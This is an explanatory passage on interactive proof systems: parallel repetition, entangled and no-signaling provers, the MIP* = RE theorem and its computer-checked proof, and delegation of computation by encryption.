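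Holenstein solves this with a shared random list. Each entry pairs a possible record with a random number between 0 and 1. Each prover goes down the list and takes the first record whose probability, by that prover's own calculation, is greater than the number beside it. If the two provers' distributions are close, they usually stop at the same entry. For example, suppose one prover needs to choose red or blue with 50% probability each, and the other needs to choose red with 60% probability and blue with 40%. They would agree half the time if they drew separately, but they agree at least 82% of the time with the shared list.

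Taken together, these steps show that some remaining copy has a winning probability of at most

v + 15 · √( (m·s + log₂(1/p)) / (n − m) ).

Suppose the provers play a million copies of the triangle game in parallel and win all ten of some particular copies with probability 0.16, as they would by playing them separately. The formula then implies that there is another copy that they win with probability at most 0.905, even given those ten wins. Their best chance of winning a single game played alone is 0.833.

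The proof picks such copies one at a time. Until it has picked about ε²n/(3000s) of them, each new copy multiplies the provers' chance of winning by at most 1 − ε/2. The exponent is 3 because the number of copies the proof can pick contributes ε² and the loss on each copy contributes another ε.

### Odd cycles and the failure of the ideal rate

For years it remained possible that the exponent could be lowered to 1, so that *n* copies would have a value of at most (1 − ε)^(Ω(n/s)). Researchers called this strong parallel repetition. It would have made the unique games conjecture, an unproven statement about how hard it is to approximate the value of certain games, equivalent to a statement about Max-Cut. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

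Raz ruled out strong parallel repetition in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, using the general form of the triangle game. On a cycle with an odd number *m* of vertices, the game's value is 1 − 1/(2m), because every two-colouring has at least one bad edge, whose ends have the same colour. If the provers play *n* copies separately, they have *n* bad edges, and each one adds to their risk of losing.

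In Raz's strategy, the provers choose the bad edges after seeing their questions. For each copy, a prover draws a bad edge at random, with probability roughly proportional to the square of the edge's distance from the prover's vertex. The bad edge is therefore most likely to lie on the far side of the cycle and almost never touches that vertex. The provers' vertices are either the same or neighbours, so their distributions are nearly identical. With Holenstein's shared list, they usually draw the same bad edges in all *n* copies. If they do, and none of these edges touches the first prover's vertex, they win every copy.

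The provers now lose almost only when they draw different lists. In one copy, the distributions differ by an amount of order 1/m. Over *n* independent copies the squares of these differences add up, so the total difference is of order √n/m. The value of *n* copies is therefore at least

1 − O(√n)/m,

where O(√n) means at most a constant times √n. Separate play gives about 1 − n/(2m) when *n* is much smaller than *m*. On a cycle of 10,001 vertices, provers who play 10,000 copies separately win all of them with probability 61%. The constants in Raz's construction work out to at least 95%. Feige, Kindler and O'Donnell had already shown that, for *n* below m², the provers can do only slightly better than this.

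For larger *n*, the provers can divide the copies into blocks and use the strategy on each block. The value is then at least (1 − ε²)^(O(n)), so the verifier needs about 1/ε² parallel copies to lower it substantially, compared with about 1/ε sequential rounds. The odd-cycle game is a projection game, so Rao's exponent of 2 is the best possible for such games. For games in general, the best exponent lies between 2 and Holenstein's 3. *Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games* extends the counterexample to a wide class of games in which each answer of either prover fits exactly one answer of the other.

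### Three or more provers

Two provers are enough for every statement in NEXP, but games with three or more matter for other reasons, including possible lower bounds on computing resources. These games are much harder to analyse. Verbitsky proved in the 1990s that the value of *n* copies tends to 0 if the value of one copy is below 1. His bound rests on the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large sets, and it falls so slowly that it gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of copies. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) shows that parallel repetition is closely connected to this area of combinatorics.

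The method of Raz and Holenstein extends to games with more provers if their questions are not too strongly correlated. The standard example of a game it does not cover is the GHZ game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. The verifier sends three provers one bit each, chosen so that the bits have an even sum. The sum of the provers' answers must be even if all three bits are 0, and odd otherwise. Isolated provers win on at most three of the four possible question triples, by a parity argument like the one for the triangle.

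The GHZ game is hard to analyze because it has a perfect solution that uses answers the rules do not allow. An answer of 1 can be treated as a half turn and an answer of 0 as no turn. If each prover could respond to a question bit of 1 with a quarter turn, the three turns would add up to zero when all question bits are 0 and to a half turn when two of them are 1, as the verifier requires. Provers can exploit this structure when the verifier checks only the combined parity of many copies, so a simple proof of exponential decay based on such parities fails.

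Researchers first proved that the value of *n* copies of the GHZ game falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n, and then that it falls exponentially. The GHZ game is an XOR game, meaning that the answers are bits and the verifier checks only their parity. *Parallel Repetition for 3-Player XOR Games* (2024) proved exponential decay for many such games with three provers. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) covered a much broader class of games, but with a far slower decay of 1/(log log … log n), with a fixed number of logarithms. *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* (2026) studied games with GHZ questions and any winning rule. It also showed that, if the questions have the same probabilities as in the GHZ game, the provers are very unlikely to win a share of the copies noticeably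 above the value of one copy.

In *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (October 2026), Braverman and Minzer proved exponential decay for every XOR game with any number of provers. They converted the game into one with twice as many provers, in which perfect solutions of the quarter-turn kind no longer exist. They then used a chain of simple inequalities to prove that the new game's value is below 1, and the same chain works for all *n* copies together. ChatGPT 6 led them to the relevant work on quantum games and proved that parallel repetition holds for games whose quantum value is below 1. They still gave Verbitsky's theorem as the best known result for arbitrary games with three or more provers.

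### Entangled and no-signaling provers

Besides a plan and random bits, some provers share entanglement, which the next section covers. Others, called no-signaling provers, can use any correlation that gives neither prover any information about the other's question.

Cleve, Slofstra, Unger and Upadhyay proved that parallel repetition is perfect for two entangled provers playing an XOR game, so the value of *n* copies is exactly the *n*th power of the value of one. Odd-cycle games are XOR games, so Raz's counterexample does not carry over to entangled provers. The theorem also limits how often isolated provers can win, because entanglement never lowers the provers' best chance of winning. Entangled provers win a single triangle game with probability about 0.933, so isolated provers win *n* parallel copies with probability at most 0.933ⁿ, which is below 1% for 67 copies.

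In other games, the proof for isolated provers can fail. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, gives an example in which the state of a pair of particles depends on both questions, but each prover's particle, taken alone, looks the same whatever the questions were. The proof relies on measuring how much one prover's view depends on the other's question. That measure would be zero here, which would wrongly imply that the provers could prepare the state without communicating.

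Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the value falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n in every entangled two-prover game with a value below 1. The exponential version remained open until August 2026, when an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra proved it. The proof appears in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, along with a version in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check step by step. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the proof starts where the 2016 paper left off. Yuen had given the problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier, but it made little progress.

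In the bound from OpenAI's proof, ε has exponent 13. Two weeks later, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) reduced it to 3, the same as in Holenstein's theorem. For ε = 1/10, this reduces the ε-dependent factor in the number of copies from ten trillion to one thousand. In October, Jain proved the cubic bound in another way and also bounded the chance that the provers win an unusually large share of the copies. The exponent cannot fall below 2 for entangled provers either, because *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) gives a counterexample with only three possible answers.

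Two no-signaling provers are easier to handle. If their value for one copy is 1 − ε, Holenstein proved that they win *n* copies with probability at most

(1 − ε²/6400)ⁿ.

The bound does not depend on the answer length, because the proof no longer requires a common record. It requires only a no-signaling correlation for the single game that is close to the provers' behaviour in copy *j*. The 2009 counterexample shows that the exponent 2 is the best possible here too.

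Extra links between the provers can help in one copy of a game and yet make no difference in two. Schmidt and colleagues calculated these values for Feige's game:

| What the provers share | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | *n* copies, *n* even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan and random bits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/2^(n/2) |
| Entanglement | 9/16 | 1/2 | between 5/16 and 1/3 | 1/2^(n/2) |
| No-signaling correlation | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2^(n/2) |

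Justin Holmgren and Lisa Yang showed in 2019 that parallel repetition does not help at all in some games with three or more no-signaling provers. The no-signaling value of these games starts below 1 and stays the same however many copies the verifier asks at once. They also proved that the no-signaling value of a repeated game either falls exponentially with the number of copies or always stays above some positive constant.

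## Provers who share quantum entanglement: MIP* = RE

Two provers in separate rooms cannot talk, but along with a plan and a list of random bits, each can bring one of a pair of entangled particles. Measurements on these particles give correlated results at any distance. No plan can reproduce all of the correlations, but neither prover can use them to send a message.

The simplest entangled pair is in a state that physicists write as (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each prover measures its own particle at an angle of its choice and gets a 0 or a 1. If the two angles are α and β, the provers get the same bit with probability

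cos²(α − β).

The two provers' results always agree when their angles are equal, always disagree when the angles are 90° apart, and agree half the time when they are 45° apart. Each prover's two possible results are equally likely whatever angle the other chooses, so a prover's result carries no information about the other's question.

John Bell showed in 1964 that a random string fixed before the questions arrive cannot reproduce everything entangled particles do. Games provide a way to measure the difference.

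### The CHSH game and the triangle

The CHSH game is named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier sends each prover a random bit. The provers must give different answers if both bits are 1, and the same answer otherwise. Provers who answer from fixed tables can win on at most three of the four question pairs. If they win on the three pairs that require equal answers, their answers to question 1 are also equal, so they lose when both bits are 1. The classical value is therefore 3/4.

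The provers share an entangled pair. The first prover measures at 0° on question 0 and at 45° on question 1. The second measures at 22.5° on question 0 and at −22.5° on question 1. Their angles are 22.5° apart when the answers should match and 67.5° apart when they should differ. For each pair of questions, they win with probability cos²(22.5°), about 0.854. Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better.

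In the triangle game, the provers can use these angles:

| Vertex | First prover measures at | Second prover measures at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 15° |
| 1 | 60° | 75° |
| 2 | 120° | 135° |

If both provers get the same vertex, their angles are 15° apart and their colours match with probability cos²(15°), about 0.933. If the second prover gets the next vertex, the angles are 75° or 105° apart, and the colours differ with the same probability. Cleve and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal. Entanglement raises the value from 5/6 to 0.933, so the verifier needs 67 sequential rounds instead of 26 to bring the provers' chance of passing below 1%.

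The advantage grows with the length of the cycle. On a cycle of *n* vertices, entangled provers lose with probability at most (π/4n)², compared with 1/(2n) for provers with only a plan. With 101 vertices, that is about one loss in 16,500 games instead of one in 202.

Entangled provers still cannot win the triangle game every time. Cleve and colleagues proved that if both provers answer with single bits, any quantum strategy that never loses can be replaced by a plan that never loses. The plan fixes one answer to each question, chosen so that the two provers' answers to any pair of questions would occur together with positive probability under the quantum strategy. Because the quantum strategy never loses, neither does the plan. The theorem does not hold for longer answers.

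### A game that entangled provers always win

In the magic square game, the provers claim to have filled a 3 × 3 grid with bits so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd sum. This is impossible, because the rows would make the total even and the columns would make it odd. The verifier asks the first prover for a random row and the second for a random column. Each answer must have the right parity, and the two must agree on the cell where the row and column cross.

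Two provers with fixed tables must disagree on at least one of the nine cells, since otherwise their common grid would satisfy all six conditions. They can limit the disagreement to one cell, so the classical value is 8/9. *Beyond the Magic Square Game* (2026) notes that the parities can be changed as long as the rows and columns still imply different totals.

With two entangled pairs, the provers win every time. Each prover holds one particle from each pair. For every cell, it performs one of the following joint measurements, which Cleve and colleagues adapted from earlier work by physicists:

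| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | X⊗Y | Y⊗X | Z⊗Z |
| Row 2 | Y⊗Z | Z⊗Y | X⊗X |
| Row 3 | Z⊗X | X⊗Z | Y⊗Y |

X, Y and Z are measurements of one particle along three perpendicular directions, each with result +1 or −1. X⊗Y means measuring X on the first particle and Y on the second, then multiplying the results. The prover writes +1 as the bit 0 and −1 as the bit 1, so the results in an even row must multiply to +1 and those in an odd column to −1.

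Measuring X on a particle disturbs its value of Y. The corresponding matrices satisfy XY = −YX, and the same holds for the other two pairs. But exchanging two joint measurements from the same row or column produces two minus signs, which cancel. A prover can therefore perform all three measurements in its row or column without their disturbing one another.

The parities follow from the rule XYZ = i, where i² = −1. Any cyclic shift of the order also gives i, and the reverse orders give −i. In the first row, the first particle contributes XYZ = i and the second contributes YXZ = −i, so the product is 1. In the first column, the particles contribute XYZ = i and YZX = i, so the product is −1. The other rows and columns work the same way.

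The provers must also agree on the shared cell. They use entangled pairs that always give opposite results when both provers measure in the same direction. Each cell involves two pairs, so the reversals cancel and the provers get the same bit.

The nine measurements satisfy six conditions that no nine bits can satisfy. Measurements that share neither a row nor a column can disturb each other, and no prover obtains all nine results, so the provers do not have a hidden grid of bits.

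### Harm and help for the verifier

A proof system that is sound against unentangled provers can become unsound when the provers share entanglement. Cleve and colleagues wrote the six conditions of the magic square as a formula with 24 clauses, which no assignment satisfies. The verifier sends one prover a clause and the other a variable from that clause. Provers who share only a plan lose at least one game in 72 on average, while entangled provers always win. Entangled provers can also convince a verifier every time that a certain graph with 32,768 vertices can be coloured with 16 colours, although it cannot.

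The proof that MIP = NEXP relies on the second prover to force the first to answer from a fixed table. These examples undermine that step. In the 24-clause game, the two provers always agree even though no suitable table exists. The original proof therefore does not show that a verifier can check NEXP statements when the provers are entangled.

But honest provers can use entanglement too. A verifier may set a task that honest provers can complete only with entanglement, and such tasks might let the verifier check statements beyond NEXP. Ji and colleagues write that entanglement "cuts both ways", and *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) makes the same point. Nobody knew in advance which effect would be stronger. When Cleve and colleagues introduced the class MIP\* in 2004, they knew of no relation between it and NEXP. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008)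 noted that even uncomputable problems might have proofs with entangled provers.

### Testing what the provers hold

The verifier exchanges only ordinary bits with the provers, but it can infer a good deal about their particles from how often they win. Provers who win the CHSH game at the maximum rate of about 85% must share an entangled pair and measure it essentially as described above. The only possible differences are in how each prover describes its own equipment and in extra particles that have no effect on the game. Physicists call this kind of inference self-testing.

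The magic square helps explain why self-testing is possible. To win every time, the provers need measurements that satisfy the six conditions. Ordinary bits cannot satisfy all six, so some of the measurements must disturb one another as X and Z do, and this restricts which state the provers can be measuring.

The proof of MIP\* = RE uses the Pauli basis test, a self-test for many entangled pairs. The verifier tells the provers to measure all their pairs in the Z direction or all in the X direction. If they pass with probability close to 1, their state and measurements must be close to the prescribed ones. For *m* pairs, the length of the questions need only be a fixed power of log *m*, so a polynomial-time verifier can test exponentially many pairs.

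Provers who both measure Z obtain the same string of *m* random bits, which the verifier did not have to send. A prover who measures X loses the result that a Z measurement would have given. The verifier can therefore make the provers generate random strings and prevent one of them from learning part of the information it could have obtained.

### From NEXP to NEEXP

In 2012, Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick proved that MIP\* contains NEXP. They showed that entanglement barely raises the value of the games of Babai and colleagues, so a verifier can still rely on these games when the provers are entangled.

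The reason is the polynomial format of the solution. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the low individual-degree test, a version of the point-and-line test in Thaler's protocol. The verifier also sometimes sends both provers the same point and checks that their values match.

If entangled provers pass this test with high probability, they behave almost as if each first measured its particles to obtain a complete polynomial, without using the question, and then evaluated it where the verifier asks. The two polynomials almost always agree. Since neither depends on the question, choosing them amounts to choosing a table of answers at random, so entanglement helps the provers here little more than shared randomness would.

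In 2019, Anand Natarajan and John Wright proved that MIP\* also contains NEEXP, the class of problems whose solutions take doubly exponential time to check. For a ten-bit claim, doubly exponential time can mean 2 to the power 2¹⁰ steps, a number with 309 digits. NEEXP is provably larger than NEXP, so their result showed that MIP and MIP\* are different classes.

The only known upper bound was RE. A program can try strategies with increasing entanglement and precision. It will eventually find one that wins with high probability if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) calls this bound "seemingly silly", since RE includes problems that no algorithm can decide. Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi had shown in *QMIP = MIP\** (2010) that a quantum verifier would not enlarge the class.

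### Compressing a game exponentially

In January 2020, Ji and colleagues proved that the upper bound is exact. Every problem in RE can be translated into the halting problem, so they only had to turn each computer program into a game. The provers can win this game with certainty if the program halts, but with probability at most 1/2 if it runs forever.

Such a game would be easy to design if the verifier had unlimited time. In game *n*, the verifier would run the program for *n* steps and accept if it had halted. But the verifier does not know how large *n* has to be, and has no time for a large *n*. Ji and colleagues therefore devised a compression procedure, which turns a family of games into a new family where game *n* stands in for game N = 2ⁿ of the old one. If the old game has value 1, so does the new one, and if the old value is at most 1/2, the new value is too. The verifier's work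 falls from a power of N to a power of *n*. The procedure has three main steps.

**The provers sample their own questions.** The questions of game N are too long for the verifier to send, so it uses a self-test to make the provers measure entangled pairs and read their questions from the results. Natarajan and Wright called this introspection.

Each prover must learn its own question, but no more about the other's than it would in the original game. For example, in the test where one prover gets a point and the other gets a line through it, some of the particles determine the point and others determine the line's direction. The verifier has the "point" prover measure the direction particles in X instead of Z, which erases the direction for that prover. A more elaborate combination of measurements hides the exact point from the "line" prover.

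Natarajan and Wright could apply this step only once, because their procedure worked for one particular distribution of questions and produced a game with a more complicated one. Ji and colleagues found a class of distributions that introspection preserves, which they call conditionally linear. To draw a question from such a distribution, one takes a random string, applies a linear function to one part of it, and uses the result to choose the linear function for the next part, repeating this for at most nine stages. The verifier can use questions of this kind to check the sampling of exponentially longer ones of the same kind, so the procedure can take its own output as input.

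**Proof checking shortens the answers.** After introspection, the provers still give answers about as long as N. Instead of reading these answers, the verifier asks for a proof that the old verifier would have accepted them. The provers write this proof in the polynomial format, and the verifier reads only a few of its values.

A prover must know both questions and both answers to write the proof. The verifier therefore gives one prover both questions and the other only one of them, as in the oracularization described earlier. Entangled provers can then fail even when they are honest, because the prover given both questions may be unable to perform both measurements without one disturbing the other. Ji and colleagues ensure at every stage that honest provers have a strategy in which the measurements for any two questions asked together are compatible.

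The first two steps weaken the test, so that cheating provers may now win with some constant probability above 1/2. To restore the gap, the verifier plays many copies of the test in parallel, which brings this probability back down to 1/2. The general theorem on repeating entangled games did not yet exist in 2020, so Ji and colleagues first modified the game by a method called anchoring, in which the verifier sometimes replaces a question with a blank and accepts any answer.

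### Applying compression to itself

The final game refers to its own rules. In game *n*, the verifier runs the program for *n* steps. If the program halts, the verifier accepts. If not, the verifier compresses its own family of games and plays game *n* of the compressed family, which is the compressed version of game 2ⁿ of the original family. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, allows a program to use its own text in this way.

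Suppose the program halts after 60,000 steps. Game 1 stands in for game 2, which stands in for game 4, and so on through game 16 to game 65,536. By game 65,536 the program has halted, so the verifier would accept whatever the provers say, and the game has value 1. Compression preserves the value 1, so games 16, 4, 2 and 1 also have value 1. The verifier plays only game 1, and its work does not depend on the program's running time. One more compression step would cover running times with almost 20,000 digits.

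If the program never halts, the chain never ends. To win game *n* more than half the time, the provers need at least as much entanglement as they would need for game 2ⁿ, and therefore as much as for every later game in the chain. Each game also requires a minimum amount that grows with *n*, so no finite amount is enough to win more than half the time, and the value is at most 1/2.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, pointed out in January 2020 that the theorem is unusual for a result about computability because it does not relativise. A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same arbitrary black box. Most arguments about computability only involve running programs, and they work equally well when the programs can consult a black box. Here the verifier checks that the small steps of a computation fit together, and the answers of an arbitrary black box cannot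 be broken into such steps.

### What the verifier gains and what honest provers need

Entangled provers can thus convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program halts, however long the program runs. For example, they could convince it that a search for a counterexample to some conjecture would succeed, even if the counterexample were too long to write down. They have no general way to convince it that a program runs forever.

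Two entangled provers and one round are enough for the verifier to check any problem in RE, and adding provers or rounds does not let it check anything outside RE.

Honest provers have to follow the program until it halts, which the verifier avoids doing, and they may need an enormous amount of entanglement. For every *n*, Ji and colleagues construct a game that provers can win with certainty, but to win more than half the time they must share a number of entangled pairs at least proportional to *n*. The description of the game is polynomially longer than the shortest program that halts after exactly *n* steps, so a game with a very short description can require more entangled pairs than there are atoms in the universe.

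No computable function of the game's length bounds this amount of entanglement. If one did, a computer could search all strategies up to that bound and solve the halting problem. Cleve and colleagues point out that if the provers share only polynomially many entangled particles, the verifier can check nothing outside NEXP. The additional power of MIP\* depends on honest provers having unlimited entanglement.

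The entanglement also has to be almost perfect. *The Computational Advantage of MIP\* Vanishes in the Presence of Noise* (2023) considers depolarising noise, which replaces part of the entangled state with pure randomness. In the triangle game, suppose that noise turns a prover's result into an unrelated coin toss with probability *p*. The provers then win with probability

0.933(1 − p) + 0.5p,

which falls below 5/6 once *p* exceeds about 23%. With more noise than this, they would do better to ignore their particles and follow a plan.

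The theorem about noise shows that a constant level of depolarising noise removes the entire advantage of MIP\* over MIP in one-round proofs with short answers, even if the provers share arbitrarily many noisy entangled pairs. Quantum computers can overcome moderate noise by error correction, but two provers would have to exchange messages to find and discard their bad pairs, which they are not allowed to do. The proof does not cover noise that only flips bits or phases, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether the advantage also disappears with longer answers or more rounds.

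### Tsirelson's problem and Connes' embedding conjecture

The theorem also settled two questions outside computer science. In the definition of MIP\*, each prover measures its own finite set of particles. In the more general commuting-operator model, both provers measure a single, possibly infinite system, and the order of their measurements must make no difference. Tsirelson's problem asks whether finite strategies can always approximate the correlations this model allows. If they could, an algorithm could approximate the value of any game by searching finite strategies for lower bounds and computing a known sequence of upper bounds. By the theorem, it could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the answer is no. In 1976, Alain Connes asked whether finite matrices can approximate every member of a certain class of infinite-dimensional algebras. Work before the theorem had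 shown that a yes to his question would imply a yes to Tsirelson's, so the answer to his is also no. Vidick treats the two questions as equivalent.

If the provers may use the commuting-operator model, the class is called MIPco. The calculations that approach the value from above eventually show that a false claim is false. This places MIPco inside coRE, the class of problems whose no-answers a program can eventually confirm. In *MIPco=coRE* (2025), Junqiao Lin proved that the two classes are equal. With these provers, a verifier can become convinced that a program never halts, but has no general way to become convinced that a program halts. A more generous rule about what the provers may share therefore gives the verifier a different class rather than a larger one, because the rule also helps cheating provers.

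Ji and colleagues described a game whose value differs between the two models, but they only estimated its size, at no more than about 10²⁰ questions and answers. In *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game*, Gao, Yu and Zhi (2026) constructed a much smaller game using group theory instead of compression. In their game, which resembles the magic square, the provers claim to have a solution to 1,417,152 parity equations in 1,889,684 variables, with three variables in each equation. The verifier sends one prover an equation and the other a variable from it.

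Provers who share only a plan can win on all but one of the 4,251,456 possible question pairs. In the commuting-operator model, provers can win every time. Gao and colleagues proved that provers with finite entanglement lose with probability at least 2 to the power −2⁵⁰⁰⁰³. No experiment could detect so small a gap, but any positive gap settles Tsirelson's problem.

Their construction builds on a theorem from September 2026. MIP\* = RE had left open whether a non-hyperlinear group exists, meaning a group that finite matrices cannot approximate. Alekseev, Liu and Thom (2026) proved that one does in *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups*. An automated reasoning system running GPT-6 Astra had found the proof on 19 September, using instructions that stated the problem but suggested no strategy.

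### Checking the proof by computer

The first version of the proof of MIP\* = RE relied on an earlier analysis of a polynomial test, and that analysis had a gap. The same gap affected the 2019 result on NEEXP. Ji and colleagues repaired both by switching to the low individual-degree test, so the argument now depends on that test being sound against entangled provers.

Lu and colleagues had AI agents translate this part into Lean under human supervision. The translation took 63 days and 126,367 lines of code. The agents found several errors in the published proof, including a condition on one parameter that had to be 400 times stricter. The final conclusion still holds with the corrected conditions.

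Lean checks that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. At one point, the agents proved a version of a lemma that was too weak for the next step, because it allowed a trivial solution in an unrelated space. One of the mathematicians behind the original test therefore compared the final statements with the published ones.

The agents then formalised the soundness of the Pauli basis test in 298.5 hours of working time. Vidick built on their library to complete a machine-checked proof of the whole theorem, which entered a public registry of formal proofs in October 2026. In this version, the repetition step does not need anchoring because it uses the general theorem on entangled games that OpenAI published in August.

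## No-signaling provers, and encryption in place of separate rooms

Even entangled provers cannot always win the triangle game, because quantum mechanics limits how strongly their answers can be correlated. No-signaling provers do not have this limit and may use any correlation, as long as no group of provers can learn anything about the others' questions from its own answers. Physicists first studied such correlations in the 1980s, in connection with Bell's work on entanglement. Cryptographers later found that a single computer answering encrypted questions can also produce them.

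### Any correlation that carries no message

Let p(a, b | s, t) be the probability that two provers answer *a* and *b* to the questions *s* and *t*. Ito (2009), in *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers*, defines a no-signaling strategy by two equations:

Σ_b p(a, b | s, t) = p₁(a | s) for every t,

Σ_a p(a, b | s, t) = p₂(b | t) for every s.

The first equation requires that the probability of each answer from the first prover depend only on that prover's own question. The second equation imposes the same condition on the second prover.

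With three or more provers, checking each prover separately can miss signaling. Suppose the third prover's question is a single bit, and the first two provers each answer with a fair coin toss, but the sum of their answers always has the same parity as that question. The two answers together reveal the question, though neither does alone. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, therefore requires that, for every group of provers, the joint probabilities of the group's answers depend only on the questions sent to that group.

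In the triangle game, no-signaling provers can answer with these probabilities:

| The provers get | red, red | red, blue | blue, red | blue, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same vertex | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| different vertices | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These answers satisfy the verifier on all six question pairs. The first prover says red with probability 1/2 whether the vertices are the same (1/2 + 0) or different (0 + 1/2). The same is true of the second prover, so both equations hold. The no-signaling value of the game is therefore 1, compared with 0.933 for entangled provers and 5/6 for isolated ones. Repeating the game does not help the verifier, because the provers never lose.

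No pair of distant provers can play this way, whether they answer from fixed tables or share entanglement. But a helper who sees both questions could do it by tossing a coin for the first answer and copying or reversing that answer for the second. The second answer then depends on the first prover's question, although its probabilities do not.

The strategy depends only on whether the two vertices are the same, so it works equally well for true and false claims. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum describe a version for 3-colouring in *Delegation for Bounded Space*. The provers give the same random colour if their vertices are equal and two different random colours otherwise. They note that every known proof system for NEXP fails against no-signaling provers.

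### What a verifier can still check

A plan is a special case of an entangled strategy, which is a special case of a no-signaling one, so each weakening of isolation can raise the cheating provers' chance of winning but never lower it. Entanglement still helped the verifier overall, because honest provers could use it to win games whose value no algorithm can compute. No-signaling correlations bring no such gain, because an algorithm can compute the provers' best chance of winning exactly.

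The algorithm treats the probabilities p(a, b | s, t) as unknowns. The triangle game has nine conceivable question pairs with four answer pairs each, which makes 36 unknowns. The chance of winning,

Σ π(s, t) · V(a, b | s, t) · p(a, b | s, t),

is a weighted sum of them, and the no-signaling conditions are linear equations. Finding the best strategy is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve in time polynomial in its size. A polynomial-time verifier has at most exponentially many possible questions and answers, so the program takes at most exponential time. It follows that everything a verifier can check with no-signaling provers lies in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Ito credits this observation to Preda. EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP, and theorists believe that all three are different.

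The same shortcut does not work for isolated provers, because their probabilities have to come from tables that list an answer to each question. With 2¹⁰⁰ questions and two possible answers to each, there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ tables.

Ito proved that the class is exactly PSPACE for two no-signaling provers and one round. The proof loosens the linear program by letting the provers leave some probability unassigned. This does not change the best score, because the provers can assign the missing probability afterwards without lowering their score. The loosened program has a special form, which lets many processors working in parallel solve it approximately in very little time. A standard result shows that a computer with little memory can simulate such a fast parallel computation, so polynomial memory is enough.

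In the other direction, Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto had shown that the one-round proof of Cai, Condon and Lipton remains sound against no-signaling provers. In that proof, the second prover receives only the questions up to a random round, so its answers cannot depend on the later questions. The first prover must match those answers, so its early answers cannot depend much on the later questions either. One prover can already prove everything in PSPACE over many rounds, so adding a second no-signaling prover reduces the number of rounds without enlarging the class.

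Adding provers helps the verifier because the no-signaling condition then applies to larger groups. Suppose the triangle has three provers, one for each vertex. The verifier picks a random edge, asks the provers at its two ends for their colours, and sends the third prover a blank question. The two colours must have the same probabilities as they would if the third prover also had to name a colour. The verifier never asks for all three colours, but if it did, at least one edge would always have the same colour at both ends. The probabilities of losing on the three edges therefore add up to at least 1, and the provers win at most 2/3 of the time. Isolated provers can also reach 2/3, by answering red, blue and red, so no-signaling correlations give no advantage here.

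Kalai and colleagues use blank questions in a similar way. Their proof system checks that a computation, written as a circuit arranged in layers, ran correctly. They show that if one layer is correct, the next must be too. Their argument treats a whole layer at a time, so the error grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Going gate by gate would not work, because each gate depends on two earlier ones and the possible error could double at every layer. Treating whole layers requires enough provers to answer for two entire layers, so the number of provers grows with the memory the computation uses. Most of these provers receive blank questions, and the verifier ignores their answers.

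A second paper by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, *How to Delegate Computations* (2013), reduced the number of provers to a power of log *t* for a computation of *t* steps. Even if *t* is exponential in the length of the claim, the number of provers is only polynomial. With that many no-signaling provers, a verifier can check exactly the problems in EXP.

The power of no-signaling proofs is only partly understood when the number of provers is between two and polynomially many. Holden and Kalai (2019), in *Non-Signaling Proofs with $O(\sqrt{\log n})$ Provers are in PSPACE*, studied proofs with *k* provers for claims of length *n*. One of their methods replaces the *k* provers with two. The first receives all *k* questions, and the second receives a random subset of them and must give the same answers. The conversion weakens the test by a factor that grows like 2^(k²), so deciding the claim takes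 memory polynomial in *n* and 2^(k²). This is polynomial in *n* only if *k* is at most about √(log n), which is about 4.5 for a claim of a million bits.

Their theorem also applies only when the soundness error is below 2^(−ck²) for some constant *c*, so it does not rule out a proof system in which three no-signaling provers prove every EXP statement with a soundness error of 1/3. That error would be hard to reduce, because parallel repetition can fail for three or more no-signaling provers.

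### One machine and many keys

A proof that is sound against no-signaling provers is also sound against provers who share entanglement. Kalai adds that this soundness would probably hold under any future theory of physics that also forbids faster-than-light messages. But the main use of these proofs involves only one prover.

Suppose a client with a weak device pays a server to run a long computation and wants to check the result without repeating the work. Two isolated servers could convince the client, but the client may have no way to keep them from communicating, and a second server costs money. In the late 1990s, Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel proposed using cryptography to make one server play all the provers. The method is easiest to describe with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It has three steps:

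1. The client draws the questions that a verifier would send to *k* provers. It creates a new key for each question, encrypts each question under its own key, and sends all of them to the server at once.
2. The server runs each honest prover's program on that prover's encrypted question. This produces *k* encrypted answers, which the server cannot read but sends back.
3. The client decrypts the answers and applies the verifier's rule.

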